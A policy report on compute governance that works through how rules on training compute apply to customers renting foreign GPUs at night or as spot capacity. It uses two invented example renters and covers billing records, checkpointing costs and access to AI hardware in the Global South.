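# Off-peak and spot use of foreign AI computing capacity, and what it means for oversight

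## How oversight by compute works, with two example rental schedules

Oversight by compute, or compute governance, means regulating artificial intelligence through the computing work that AI models use. "Compute" refers to that work or to the hardware that supplies it. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The European Union therefore attaches duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and the United States restricts who may obtain advanced chips. Such rules work only if someone can see who is using how much compute.

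Much of the world's compute is for rent. A developer can rent chips in another country for eight hours a night, when local demand is low, or buy spot capacity, which is spare hardware that the seller offers at a discount and can take back at short notice. When a session ends, the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and resumes from it the next night. Whether anyone can still see this training depends on what a rule counts and who keeps the records.

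### Why regulators look at compute

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or human talent, the other ingredients of AI, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms make the hardware. A cluster of 20,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. Whoever holds a chip can cut a user off from it, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. Chips have a known speed, and an inspector can count them. One company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

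Renting weakens detectability most. Satellite images may reveal a data centre but not its tenants. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding the building does not identify the models inside, and that the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines. A developer who rents some of the chips for part of the night adds little that an outsider could notice.

The provider, the company that rents out the hardware, is better placed to track how much computing a customer uses. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), customers rent processors, storage and networking remotely. They are usually billed by the chip-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour, at any time of day or night. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that providers already record names, billing addresses, payment details, dates and times of access, the type of hardware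 each customer requested, and the hours of use. A customer can fake much of the personal information, but Heim and colleagues judged the hardware and hours highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter.

Each of these records covers only one company. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says regulators could already use billing records and similar data for monitoring, but that these cover neither privately owned machines nor a customer's combined use across several providers. Ansari also finds that existing threshold rules rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. A regulator may therefore have no way to combine the records of night-time use, even though they exist.

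*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calls compute an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training threshold works only if advanced models need large, monitored clusters and models below the threshold do not become dangerous. A rented cluster counts as monitored only if the provider keeps usable records and an authority can obtain them. The thresholds also leave out inference, the running of a finished model, and according to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing regime attaches a duty to it. A provider's chip-hours therefore give only an upper limit on training, since the customer may have used some of them for other work.

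### What a rule can measure

A rule can look at four different facts about a rental:

- who the customer is, and who stands behind the customer, which know-your-customer (KYC) checks are meant to establish;
- how much hardware the customer has available at once;
- how much compute a model has used in total;
- where the hardware and the customer are.

Identity and location do not change with the time of day, although a customer can obscure both by working through intermediaries. The two quantities are easy to confuse, partly because their units look almost the same. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is a total number of FLOP, while FLOP per second is a speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of the A100, an older Nvidia chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform a total of 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

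A capacity threshold limits how much hardware is available at once, regardless of how many hours it is used. A cumulative threshold limits the total compute used on a model, however long that takes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives typical thresholds of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for a cluster and 10²⁵ FLOP for a model.

A limit on computing capacity and a limit on cumulative operations can catch different renters. It takes about 101,000 H100s to reach the capacity limit, a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At 40% of that peak, they perform 10²⁵ operations, the cumulative limit, in just under three days. A cluster one hundredth the size stays far below the capacity limit but reaches the cumulative limit after about 289 days of continuous work. Someone who rents the larger cluster for a single day is over the capacity limit from the start but performs only about a third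 of the operations needed to reach the cumulative limit.

That is a reason to limit both total compute and speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify thresholds, and three of those include both kinds of limit. Heim and colleagues similarly recommend that providers estimate a customer's speed as well as total compute. A customer who trains part of a model with one provider and continues with another can stay below a cumulative limit with each, but the speed may still show that the customer is working at a scale where the limit matters.

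### From chip-hours to total compute

To turn a rental into a total, multiply four numbers:

compute = chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds of use

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models. If the number of chips changes during training, a developer can calculate each period separately and add up the results. For nightly sessions, each night is a separate period, and the idle hours between them add nothing to the total.

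Nvidia lists a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the main version of the H100, but that figure assumes sparsity, in which the chip skips numbers that developers have set to zero. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, about 989 trillion. Real training never reaches the peak because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of peak, an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per chip-hour.

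The 40% is a moderate assumption. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, puts the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a measured 56% on H100s. At the low end, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on the newer B300 chip. A chip can still be fast at a low share of its peak, since 21% of the B300's much higher peak is about 4.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

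Stopping and restarting also wastes time. In the Beam training, the average fell from 21% to 18% once the team counted the warm-up after restarts. Nightly rental means a restart every evening, so 40% may be too high an estimate for it. But interruptions by themselves don't prevent the training of a large model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training on about 16,000 chips, counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, and Meta still kept effective training time above 90%.

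### The two schedules

This section applies each rule to the same two invented customers, SMALL and LARGE. Both rent H100s abroad for eight hours a night, train with 16-bit numbers and achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second on each chip.

SMALL rents 64 chips for 60 nights:

64 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × (60 × 8 × 3,600) ≈ 4.4 × 10²² FLOP

LARGE rents 4,096 chips for 180 nights:

4,096 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × (180 × 8 × 3,600) ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

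SMALL is a research project that uses 30,720 chip-hours, about twice the 15,632 that *Deep Ignorance* reports for training its model end to end. LARGE is an industrial undertaking that uses more compute in one night than SMALL uses in total. Its own total is somewhat above a fifth of what Erben and colleagues estimate for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024.

The two schedules also differ in how much power they draw. Sastry and colleagues use 10.2 kilowatts for a system of eight H100s. At that rate, SMALL draws about 82 kilowatts and LARGE a little over 5 megawatts, before cooling. No one will find SMALL from its electricity use. LARGE would be noticeable if it had its own facility, but less so as one tenant in a data centre many times that size.

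If LARGE continues past its 180 nights, adding about 4.7 × 10²² FLOP each night, it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after about 212 nights. Above that total, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The same chips running around the clock would reach it in 71 days, so part-time use delays the cumulative total but does not reduce it. The delay is a disadvantage, since 212 nights is about seven months and Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a leading training run at two to four months.

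A developer who wants the result sooner has to rent more chips. Completing LARGE's total computation in 180 days would take about 1,365 H100s running day and night. Running them only eight hours a day triples the number needed, so a developer who trains at night and keeps the same deadline looks larger under a capacity threshold. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU*, by Miotti, would require licensing or monitoring for hardware above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. LARGE's peak speed is about forty times the hardware threshold from the first night, but its total computation is still below the model threshold when training ends.

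The estimate that puts LARGE under 10²⁵ FLOP is less certain than its decimals suggest, because it depends on the share of peak speed the chips reach. At the 56% achieved in *Deep Ignorance*, the same nights would give LARGE about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 21% only 4.4 × 10²⁴. The bill would be for 5.9 million chip-hours in either case. A provider that knows nothing beyond the bill can say only that the total cannot exceed 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the result at full peak speed with 16-bit numbers. To tell whether LARGE is above or below 10²⁵, the provider would need measurements from the chips or a figure from the customer.

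US export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs, use another measure of capacity, total processing performance (TPP). The bureau's rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines TPP as a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it processes. If a chip handles several lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The speed excludes any gain from sparsity. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The H100's TPP is about 15,800 (989 × 16).

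The definition covers a single chip. Multiplying by the number of chips gives a figure for everything a customer rents at once.

| | SMALL | LARGE |
|---|---|---|
| H100s available at once | 64 | 4,096 |
| Use | 8 hours a night, 60 nights | 8 hours a night, 180 nights |
| Chip-hours | 30,720 | 5,898,240 |
| Total compute | 4.4 × 10²² FLOP | 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Combined peak speed | 6.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second | 4.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |
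| Combined TPP | about 1 million | about 65 million |

Total compute can change while TPP stays the same, even with the same hardware and hours. The H100's peak speed doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers, and the European Commission's guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If LARGE switched to 8-bit training and still achieved 40% of peak, its total would double to about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its TPP would stay at 65 million, because the shorter numbers cancel out the higher speed. TPP also doesn't depend on time, so the 4,096 chips come to 65 million whether LARGE rents them for 180 nights or for one hour.

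## How idle and off-peak GPU capacity is sold and used for training

A company that runs AI models for the public needs enough GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, to handle its busiest hour, so some of them stand idle at other times. The company can lend these to its own researchers, and a cloud provider with idle GPUs can sell time on them cheaply to outsiders. In both cases, the users have to give up the GPUs when regular customers need them again, so this capacity suits only work that can stop and start again.

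### Runway's GPUs over a day

*Borrowing the Night* (Dorsey and Kafonek, 2026) describes how Runway, which makes video-generation models, lends GPUs to its researchers overnight. Demand from Runway's users peaks at about 9am US Eastern time and is lowest at about 8pm, when it can be less than half the peak. If Runway's users needed 1,000 GPUs at the peak, around 500 would be free at the lowest point, and fewer in the hours on either side.

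Runway can't lend every idle GPU, because it has to keep some free for sudden bursts of requests. As the GPUs get busier, the average wait grows in proportion to 1 / (1 − ρ), where ρ is the share of capacity in use. By this rule, the wait is about 10 times as long as the job itself at 90% use and 50 times at 98%. A large pool needs proportionally less spare capacity, because bursts even out. Dorsey and Kafonek put the safe level of use at about 70% for four GPUs and above 95% for 400.

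Runway divides the week into five periods, including weekday nights and the weekday peak from 8:30am to 12:30pm. For each period, a program takes the last seven days of requests and adds GPUs to each model until 98% of requests would meet their target waiting time. The remaining GPUs go to research. Production and research run on separate clusters so a faulty experiment can't take down the public service. Moving a machine between them means emptying it, shutting it down and rebuilding it in the other cluster, which takes 20 to 60 minutes. An owner who lost that time at both ends of an eight-hour night would have between 6 hours and 7 hours 20 minutes to lend.

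When production needs the machines again, Runway's software stops the jobs on them, by force if necessary, and returns them to production. The jobs go back to a queue and can later resume from a checkpoint. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) explains that Runway reserves GPUs for critical training runs and uses borrowed ones for evaluations, experiments and other work that tolerates interruption. A company that can choose between reserved and borrowed GPUs would be unlikely to put a training run the size of LARGE (4,096 H100s) on borrowed ones.

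Dorsey and Kafonek report more GPUs for research and shorter waits for users, but they give no figure for what research gains overnight. They also recall the first night that production emptied a whole block of machines. Runway's measured gain of more than 20 percentage points in GPU utilisation comes from a different scheme, in which research teams lend one another GPUs they have reserved but aren't using.

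DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, does much the same as Runway. In a 2025 overview that Atlas Cloud reposted, it described using all its machines for inference at daytime peaks and moving some of them to research and training at night. Smaller companies can copy the method from Google Cloud's tutorial *Optimize GKE resource utilization for mixed AI/ML training and inference workloads*, which sets up a low-priority training job beside a high-priority public service on the same GPUs.

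### Off-peak hours in other time zones

Runway has users worldwide, but most of its traffic comes during North American working hours. Demand therefore falls outside those hours, wherever the GPUs are. In summer, 8pm in New York is 1am in London, 5:30am in Delhi and 9am in Tokyo. If Runway rented its spare GPUs to outsiders, a researcher in London would leave a job running overnight, while one in Tokyo could use them during the working day. GPUs in a Tokyo data centre that served American users would also be free during Tokyo's day, so an inspector looking for off-peak training there would need to visit during the day.

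Other companies' offers give an idea of when their GPUs are busy. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled users' limits outside 8am to 2pm Eastern time on weekdays, which suggests a peak close to Runway's. DeepSeek's discount follows different hours. Since August 17, 2026, it has charged half price outside 9am to noon and 2pm to 6pm Beijing time, according to TechNode, and The Standard reported that it later extended the lower price to whole weekends. In summer, 9am to noon in Beijing is 9pm to midnight in New York, just after Runway's lowest point.

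These discounts apply to the use of finished models and don't let anyone train on the companies' GPUs. But they show that a company's off-peak hours can fall during the working day in other countries. DeepSeek's earlier discount ran from 12:30am to 8:30am Beijing time, which covered daytime in Europe and the United States, according to The News International's 2025 article *Chinese AI DeepSeek cuts off-peak pricing for developers by up to 75%*.

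### What outsiders can rent

Outside customers get idle GPUs mainly as spot capacity. Google Cloud's *Spot VMs* lists discounts of up to 91% off the standard price. Google sets no minimum or maximum period of use and doesn't guarantee availability. When it takes a machine back, it gives the machine up to 30 seconds to shut down. Customers can request an extra 120 seconds' warning, which Google still labels a preview feature. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sends a warning two minutes ahead on a "best effort" basis. It also sends an earlier signal when a machine is at higher risk of being taken back.

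According to AWS's *Spot Instance interruptions*, the company takes back spot machines mainly because it needs the capacity for something else. Customers can also set a maximum price, and they lose the machine if the spot price goes above it. AWS warns that setting a maximum price makes interruptions more frequent.

Google Cloud and AWS give customers only a rough idea of the risk of interruption. Google Cloud says the risk is generally low but varies by day and by zone (one or more data centres within a region). AWS publishes past interruption rates in bands, by machine type and region (*AWS Spot Instance Advisor*). In April 2026, Holori's *AWS p6-b200.48xlarge Price* listed a rate below 5% in the cheapest zone for a machine with eight B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. The spot price there was $26.57 an hour, 74% below the standard price. Over 24 hours it had ranged from $26.07 to $26.57, so waiting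 for a cheaper hour would have saved at most 2%.

A customer who wants a guaranteed start can reserve a block of machines instead. Under the terms in AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, the customer picks a start up to eight weeks ahead and a length of one to 14 days, or a whole number of weeks up to 182 days. AWS begins shutting the machines down 30 minutes before the reservation ends. One block holds up to 64 machines, and a customer can have up to 256 across several blocks. With eight H100s per machine, 256 machines provide 2,048 H100s, half of what LARGE uses.

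Blocks come in whole days, so they suit nightly work poorly. SMALL, the example customer with 64 H100s for 60 nights, would do better to book a 21-day block and run day and night, which would complete its 30,720 chip-hours in 20 days. At the August 2026 rates in AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, the block would cost about $152,000 abroad. An H100-hour costs $4.72 in Tokyo, Mumbai, London and several other foreign locations, compared with $5.19 in the United States, so renting abroad saves 9%.

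traeai's *使用 EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML 和 SageMaker Training Plans 预留短期 GPU*, a repost of an AWS article from May 2026, put block prices at 40% to 50% below the standard price. AWS raised block prices by about 20% on July 1, its second increase of the year, Converge Digest reported. If the standard price stayed the same, the discount shrank to about 28% to 40%.

A third group of sellers pools other companies' idle machines. Fierce Network's *Can an old networking concept solve today's compute shortage?* describes Kinesis Network, whose software swaps machines in and out of a customer's job as owners' spare capacity changes, and names Akash and Hivenet as competitors. A Kinesis co-founder claimed that most servers in data centres are 75% to 85% idle, but this figure comes from a seller and covers servers of all kinds. Runway's queues also show why an owner can't lend out all of its idle capacity.

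Prices on such marketplaces can jump. In the week to November 14, 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* recorded a 99% rise in the cheapest offer for one version of the A100 on Vast.ai. Prices in the wider rental market were less erratic but still moved substantially. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported that an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, 22% more than a month before. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put actual transactions at specialist GPU clouds at $2.74 in mid-October and the median advertised price at $3.53. At $2.74 an hour, SMALL's 60 nights would cost about $84,000 and LARGE's 180 nights about $16 million.

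### When and where spot GPUs are available

Li, Xia and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent measurement of spot GPU availability by hour and region in *SkyNomad*. Every ten minutes for 14 days, they checked whether they could get 16 machines with one H100 each in 13 of Google's zones. The checks alone cost about $9,000.

Only one of the zones that Li and colleagues describe had a clear daily pattern. In that zone, on the US east coast, GPUs were available at night and unavailable during the day. In one Southeast Asian zone, GPUs were plentiful for the first half of the study period and unavailable for the second. A zone in India had GPUs 95% of the time, but at four times the price of the cheapest zone.

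Li and colleagues also calculated how long a job on all 16 machines would last if losing any one of them stopped the whole job. The median ranged from less than an hour in one European zone to more than 20 hours in the Indian one. Interruptions came in clusters. In one US zone, 90% of them fell in 85 of the 360 hours in a 15-day period. A machine that had already run for a long time was also likely to keep running.

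A low interruption rate for one machine can therefore mislead someone who needs many. Suppose each eight-GPU machine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being lost in any hour, independently of the rest. SMALL, with eight machines, would get through an eight-hour night without a loss 94% of the time, while LARGE, with 512, would do so less than 2% of the time. Real losses are clustered, so these figures are only a rough guide, but LARGE would have to expect interruptions on most nights. It is also unclear whether LARGE could find 4,096 spot H100s in one place, since Li and colleagues tried to get only 16.

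However, different zones seldom run out at the same time. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which, when a customer could choose among more than four regions, at least one had capacity about 99% of the time, and they saw similar availability with six. Two years earlier, Strati, Elvinger and colleagues (2024) had much more trouble getting GPUs. In *ML Training with Cloud GPU Shortages*, they asked for eight A100s in each of three Google zones every two hours for a day, and Google granted only a small fraction of the requests. The two experiments used different chips and different zones, so the difference in their results doesn't show that shortages in general have eased.

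### From request to restart

A training run on spot capacity starts with an account and a quota, the number of GPUs that the provider lets a customer use. Google Cloud grants GPU quotas region by region, so a customer who plans to move between regions needs a quota in each one beforehand. The customer then requests machines, but a spot request may fail, and the only sure way to find out is to try. SkyNomad, a scheduling program built by Li and colleagues, tests every region about once every two hours by starting a machine and immediately shutting it down. These tests cost $1 to $3 per job.

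Once the machines start, they need to load software, training data and the latest checkpoint before they can continue training. This took about 6 minutes in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The delay adds up for a job that runs in short sessions with short interruptions between them.

A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a file that holds the model's weights and the optimizer state (the running figures that the training method uses to decide how to change each weight). The checkpoint for a model with 13 billion parameters is 180 gigabytes, according to *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs* (2025). It has to go to separate storage because a customer who loses a spot machine may also lose the disks inside it.

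Customers may not have time for a last save after the warning. Saving 180 gigabytes requires a write speed of 1.5 gigabytes per second with two minutes' warning, and 6 gigabytes per second with 30 seconds. Splitting the save across several machines helps, but the connection to storage is typically about ten times slower than the connections between training machines. Customers save at regular intervals so that they don't depend on the warning.

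The job can then wait for a machine in the same place or continue somewhere else. It may get a different number or type of GPUs. Ordinary checkpoints are hard to reuse in that case because each GPU writes its own file. AutoHet, the system in *Diving into 3D Parallelism with Heterogeneous Spot Instance GPUs*, saves the model layer by layer so it can divide the layers again among whatever GPUs are available.

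In one test run by Li and colleagues, a training job moved around the world in a day. The job adapted a small language model on a single machine with four GPUs and needed about 30 hours of computing within 45 hours. After 5.6 hours, it lost its machine in Oregon and moved to one in Ohio at $1.81 an hour. SkyNomad, the scheduling system, predicted that the new machine would last four hours, so the $2 charge for moving the checkpoint added 50 cents an hour. The total of $2.31 was still less than the value SkyNomad assigned to an hour of progress, about $2.50.

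The job was behind schedule after four interruptions in Ohio, and at hour 13 SkyNomad moved it to Tokyo at $2.32 an hour. The job lost that machine about three hours later. SkyNomad then paused it because no available machine was worth the price, and restarted it in Frankfurt at hour 20 for $2.65 an hour. A few hours later, SkyNomad found a cheap machine in Ohio again and moved the job back.

SkyNomad can be selective because it can fall back on a machine at the standard price. It switches to one, and stays there, when the time left before the deadline is less than the time needed for the remaining work plus two restarts. A customer with no time to spare pays the standard price from the start. In simulations based on the recorded availability, a 100-hour job with no slack cost $4,000 to $5,000, while the same job with 200 hours to finish cost $420.

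### How often to save

Saving often wastes time on saving. Saving rarely wastes more work when an interruption comes, on average half of what the job has done between two saves. The share of rented time that a customer loses is roughly

save time / interval + interval / (2 × time between interruptions) + restart time / time between interruptions

Take the 180-gigabyte checkpoint again and suppose that training pauses for two minutes while the machines write it. If interruptions come every four hours on average and a restart takes six minutes, the losses are:

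| Time between saves | Saving | Repeated work | Restarting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 20.0% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 24.6% |
| 30 minutes | 6.7% | 6.3% | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| 2 hours | 1.7% | 25.0% | 2.5% | 29.2% |

The best interval between saves is the square root of (2 × save time × time between interruptions), here about 31 minutes. If interruptions came every hour, the best interval would be about 15 minutes, and the customer would still lose 36% of the rented time. If they came every 20 hours, as in the steadiest zone that Li and colleagues measured, the loss would fall to about 6%.

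A training job loses much less time to saving and restarting when the customer knows in advance when access to the GPUs will end. A job that has the GPUs for eight uninterrupted hours every night needs one save at the end and one restart the next evening. With the same figures, that takes 8 minutes out of 480, or 1.7%, plus the time for any extra saves made in case a machine breaks down.

The provider bills for every chip-hour, including those spent saving progress and repeating lost work. Billed chip-hours therefore overstate the compute that went into a finished model, and the error is larger for runs with many interruptions.

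### What it costs to move

Cloud providers charge for data that leaves a region. Li and colleagues found rates from $0.02 per gigabyte in the United States and Europe to $0.14 in South America and Africa. Moving the 500 gigabytes of checkpoints for a model with 14 billion parameters cost roughly $10 from the United States to Europe and about $40 from Asia to the United States. These charges made up as much as 16% of a job's total cost in their experiments. With the largest checkpoints, SkyNomad mostly moved jobs between zones within a region, which could avoid the charges.

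Waiting for a checkpoint to transfer can cost more than the transfer itself. In 2024, Strati and colleagues measured transfer speeds of 1.45 gigabytes per second between two machines in the same Google zone, 0.63 between two US regions and 0.18 between the United States and Europe. At those speeds, a 180-gigabyte checkpoint takes about 2, 5 and 17 minutes to transfer. If SMALL kept 64 H100s waiting for 17 minutes at $2.74 per GPU-hour, it would pay about $49 for idle GPUs, compared with $3.60 for the transfer at the lowest rate. Sending parts of the file in parallel is faster, and SkyNomad shortens the wait by copying the checkpoint while the new machine is still starting.

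A developer who can already choose among a few regions saves only a little more by moving jobs across borders. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a job free to use all 13 zones cost about $650. A job restricted to the United States cost $700, one restricted to Asia $870, and one restricted to Europe, where only two zones were available, $950. A developer legally required to keep data in one country or continent can still use cheap spot capacity.

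A job that moves this way runs in one place at a time, and data crosses between regions only when the job moves. Training one model in several places at once is a separate problem that requires constant data exchange between them.

### The records of a rented run

Each step of such a run adds something to the account, payment and usage records that cloud providers already keep.

| Step | Record | What it leaves open |
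|---|---|---|
| Account and quota | Name, payment details, GPUs allowed in each region | Who stands behind the customer |
| Start | Type and number of machines, region, time | What the machines are computing |
| Checkpoint | Amount of data in storage and the charge for it | Whether the data is a model |
| Interruption | Time at which the provider took the machine back | Whether the work continues elsewhere |
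| Move | Gigabytes that left the region | What the customer moved |
| End | Chip-hours and price | How much of the time went into training |

In AWS's example of a bill for a block, a customer reserves four eight-GPU machines in Ohio for 48 hours in March 2025 and shuts them down an hour early. The bill lists 192 machine-hours reserved and 188 used. It includes the hours used only because the customer chose an operating system that costs extra. AWS charges nothing for standard Linux, so with Linux the bill would show only the reservation, and anyone who wanted the hours used would have to look in AWS's other logs.

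The job moved from Oregon to Tokyo and Frankfurt entirely within AWS, which could reconstruct its full history from one customer's records. An authority in Japan that asked only about machines in Japan would find a little over three hours of work on four small GPUs. SkyNomad doesn't yet move jobs between providers, and Li and colleagues expect that to be harder and to have higher transfer costs. A customer who moved a job this way would leave each provider with only part of the record. If the customer rents through a reseller such as Kinesis, the machine's owner may know only the reseller and not the customer, whom the reseller does know.

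Runway's night-time research is harder to notice from outside than any of this. Runway reserves its GPUs from cloud providers and pays for them day and night. When a machine switches from making videos for customers to training a model, the provider may see it move from one cluster to another, but the number of chip-hours stays the same, Runway pays nothing extra, and no new customer appears.

How much training runs on spot or off-peak capacity is unknown. Google Cloud and AWS explain in their documentation how to train on spot machines, but not how many of their spot hours are used for training. Li and colleagues measured the capacity Google had available, but not what other customers used it for. Runway and DeepSeek train on GPUs that their users leave idle, but haven't said how many chip-hours they get that way.

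## Researchers in countries with little AI hardware

The Oxford Internet Institute points out that AI researchers in most countries have to send their data abroad to train a model. They rent foreign chips because no cloud provider offers suitable ones at home. Any rule on foreign customers applies to them as well as to the companies that regulators worry about.

### Where the chips are

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) made the first attempt to map the AI hardware that anyone can rent. In October 2023, they used the websites and customer interfaces of six large cloud providers, three American and three Chinese, to list every cloud region and the Nvidia chips customers could rent in each.

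"Compute North vs. Compute South" sorts countries into three groups by the AI chips that major cloud providers offered there. Seventeen countries, the "Compute North", had at least one cloud region with A100s or H100s, the chips best suited to training. Thirteen, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which is more useful for running finished models. All other countries, the "Compute Desert", had no AI chips from these providers. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the ninth was in the Netherlands.

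*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) repeated the census and added three European providers. The newer figures here come from ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

| | October 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud regions | 187 | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 101 | 132 |
| of these, in the United States | 22 | 26 |
| of these, in China | 27 | 22 |
| Countries with training hardware | 17 | 24 |
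| Countries with hardware only for running models | 13 | 9 |
| South American countries with AI chips | 4 | 1 (Brazil) |

Training hardware seems to have spread, but the two censuses are hard to compare. The first lists V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru in 2023, while the second lists no AI chips there a year later. Providers may have removed the chips, or the second census may have used a stricter definition of AI hardware.

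Neither census counts chips, because providers keep the numbers confidential. Experts told Lehdonvirta and colleagues that some regions have so few chips that only a limited number of customers can use them. A country can therefore count as hosting training hardware without having 64 H100s free for SMALL. Counting regions also understates the American share. The United States has a fifth of the regions with AI chips, but it had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters as of May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

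The OECD now collects similar data automatically, for individual availability zones instead of whole regions, but its data also don't show how many chips each zone has. Its classification is more favorable to the Compute South because it rates the V100 as good enough for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. A researcher who only wants to adapt an existing model to a local language may therefore not need computing capacity abroad.

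India has gained the most obvious new capacity. In 2023, it had one region with A100s and none with H100s. It now has AWS's reserved H100s in Mumbai and the steady but expensive spot H100s that Li and colleagues found. An Indian researcher can therefore train models in India, but may still save money by using capacity abroad.

In Africa, only South Africa had AI chips in the second census. The company Cassava plans to build five data centres across the continent for $500 million (Satariano and Mozur, 2025). It expected them to meet only 10% to 20% of the region's demand for AI computing. Unreliable electricity is another obstacle. *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026) describes blackouts as a daily reality in much of West and Central Africa.

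### How much computing these users buy

Tsado and Lee (2024), in *Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power*, analysed the 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that Lee founded. Of these, 1% had GPUs in their offices, 4% paid for cloud GPUs, and the other 95% used ordinary laptops or Google Colab, a free service with usage limits.

Most of the researchers who paid could afford about $1,000 a month. Tsado and Lee estimated that this bought two hours a day on one older A100, or nearly $17 an hour. At the October 2026 rate of $2.74 an hour, the same budget would buy 12 hours a day on one H100. Buying SMALL's 30,720 chip-hours on that budget would still take seven years.

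Academics elsewhere don't have much more. In an April 2024 survey of university AI researchers, 85% had no cloud budget (*$100K or 100 Days*, 2024). A typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time (*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 2026). SMALL, with 64 GPUs, is therefore a large project for this group.

The World Economic Forum (2025) estimates unmet demand for training compute among African researchers and smaller companies at 7 million GPU-hours over three years. LARGE alone uses 5.9 million GPU-hours. If all 7 million were H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, they would total about 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for a single model.

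### Evidence of renting at off-peak hours

The best-known case is Qhala, a Kenyan start-up that is building a language model for African languages and rents data centres outside Africa. Satariano and Mozur reported that its employees cram their work into the morning, while most American programmers are asleep, because data then travels faster. The reporters don't mention cheaper or more plentiful GPUs as a reason.

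Others have changed the story in retelling it. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI development* says that Kenyan start-ups work at night to rent foreign capacity at lower cost. Shikwambane (2025), in *Locked Out by Design*, a post for the South African company Lelapa AI, writes that African start-ups in general work while Silicon Valley sleeps. The post draws on the New York Times article and adds no measurements.

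Tsado and Lee had made a stronger claim some months earlier. They wrote that Africans using donated cloud credits typically have to wait for GPUs until users in the United States, or wherever the GPUs are, have finished work for the day. They gave no data on waiting times.

People have described off-peak renting by these researchers more often than they have measured it. Qhala's hours don't match the quietest period for GPUs very well. In summer, 8am to noon in Nairobi is 1am to 5am in New York. Runway's quietest hour, 8pm in New York, is 3am in Nairobi. A start-up could still use the quietest period by leaving a job to run overnight, since training can run unattended.

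### Whose law applies

Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude from their map that the location of data centres affects which countries can regulate AI, because states can enforce their laws most easily on their own territory. A country that hosts training hardware could, for example, require an audit of the algorithm and the data before anyone trains a model there. A Compute South country has less influence over training but can control which systems run on local machines. A country in the Desert can neither influence training nor control which systems run, unless it is rich enough to build its own computing capacity or has diplomatic influence over a host country.

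Suppose that SMALL is a team in Nairobi renting from AWS in Tokyo. It trains from 10pm to 6am Japanese time, which is 4pm to midnight in Kenya. Three governments then have some claim:

| | Basis of the claim | What it could inspect | How it could stop the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | The machines are in Japan | The data centre and AWS's local records | Order AWS to end the rental |
| United States | AWS is an American company | Data AWS holds, even abroad, with a warrant | Order AWS to end the rental, though Japan might object |
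| Kenya | The team works in Kenya | The team's own computers and papers | Act against the team |

AWS itself could also close the account, faster than any of the three could. Kenya is in the weakest position to find out what its own researchers are training, because it would have to ask the team, AWS or another government.

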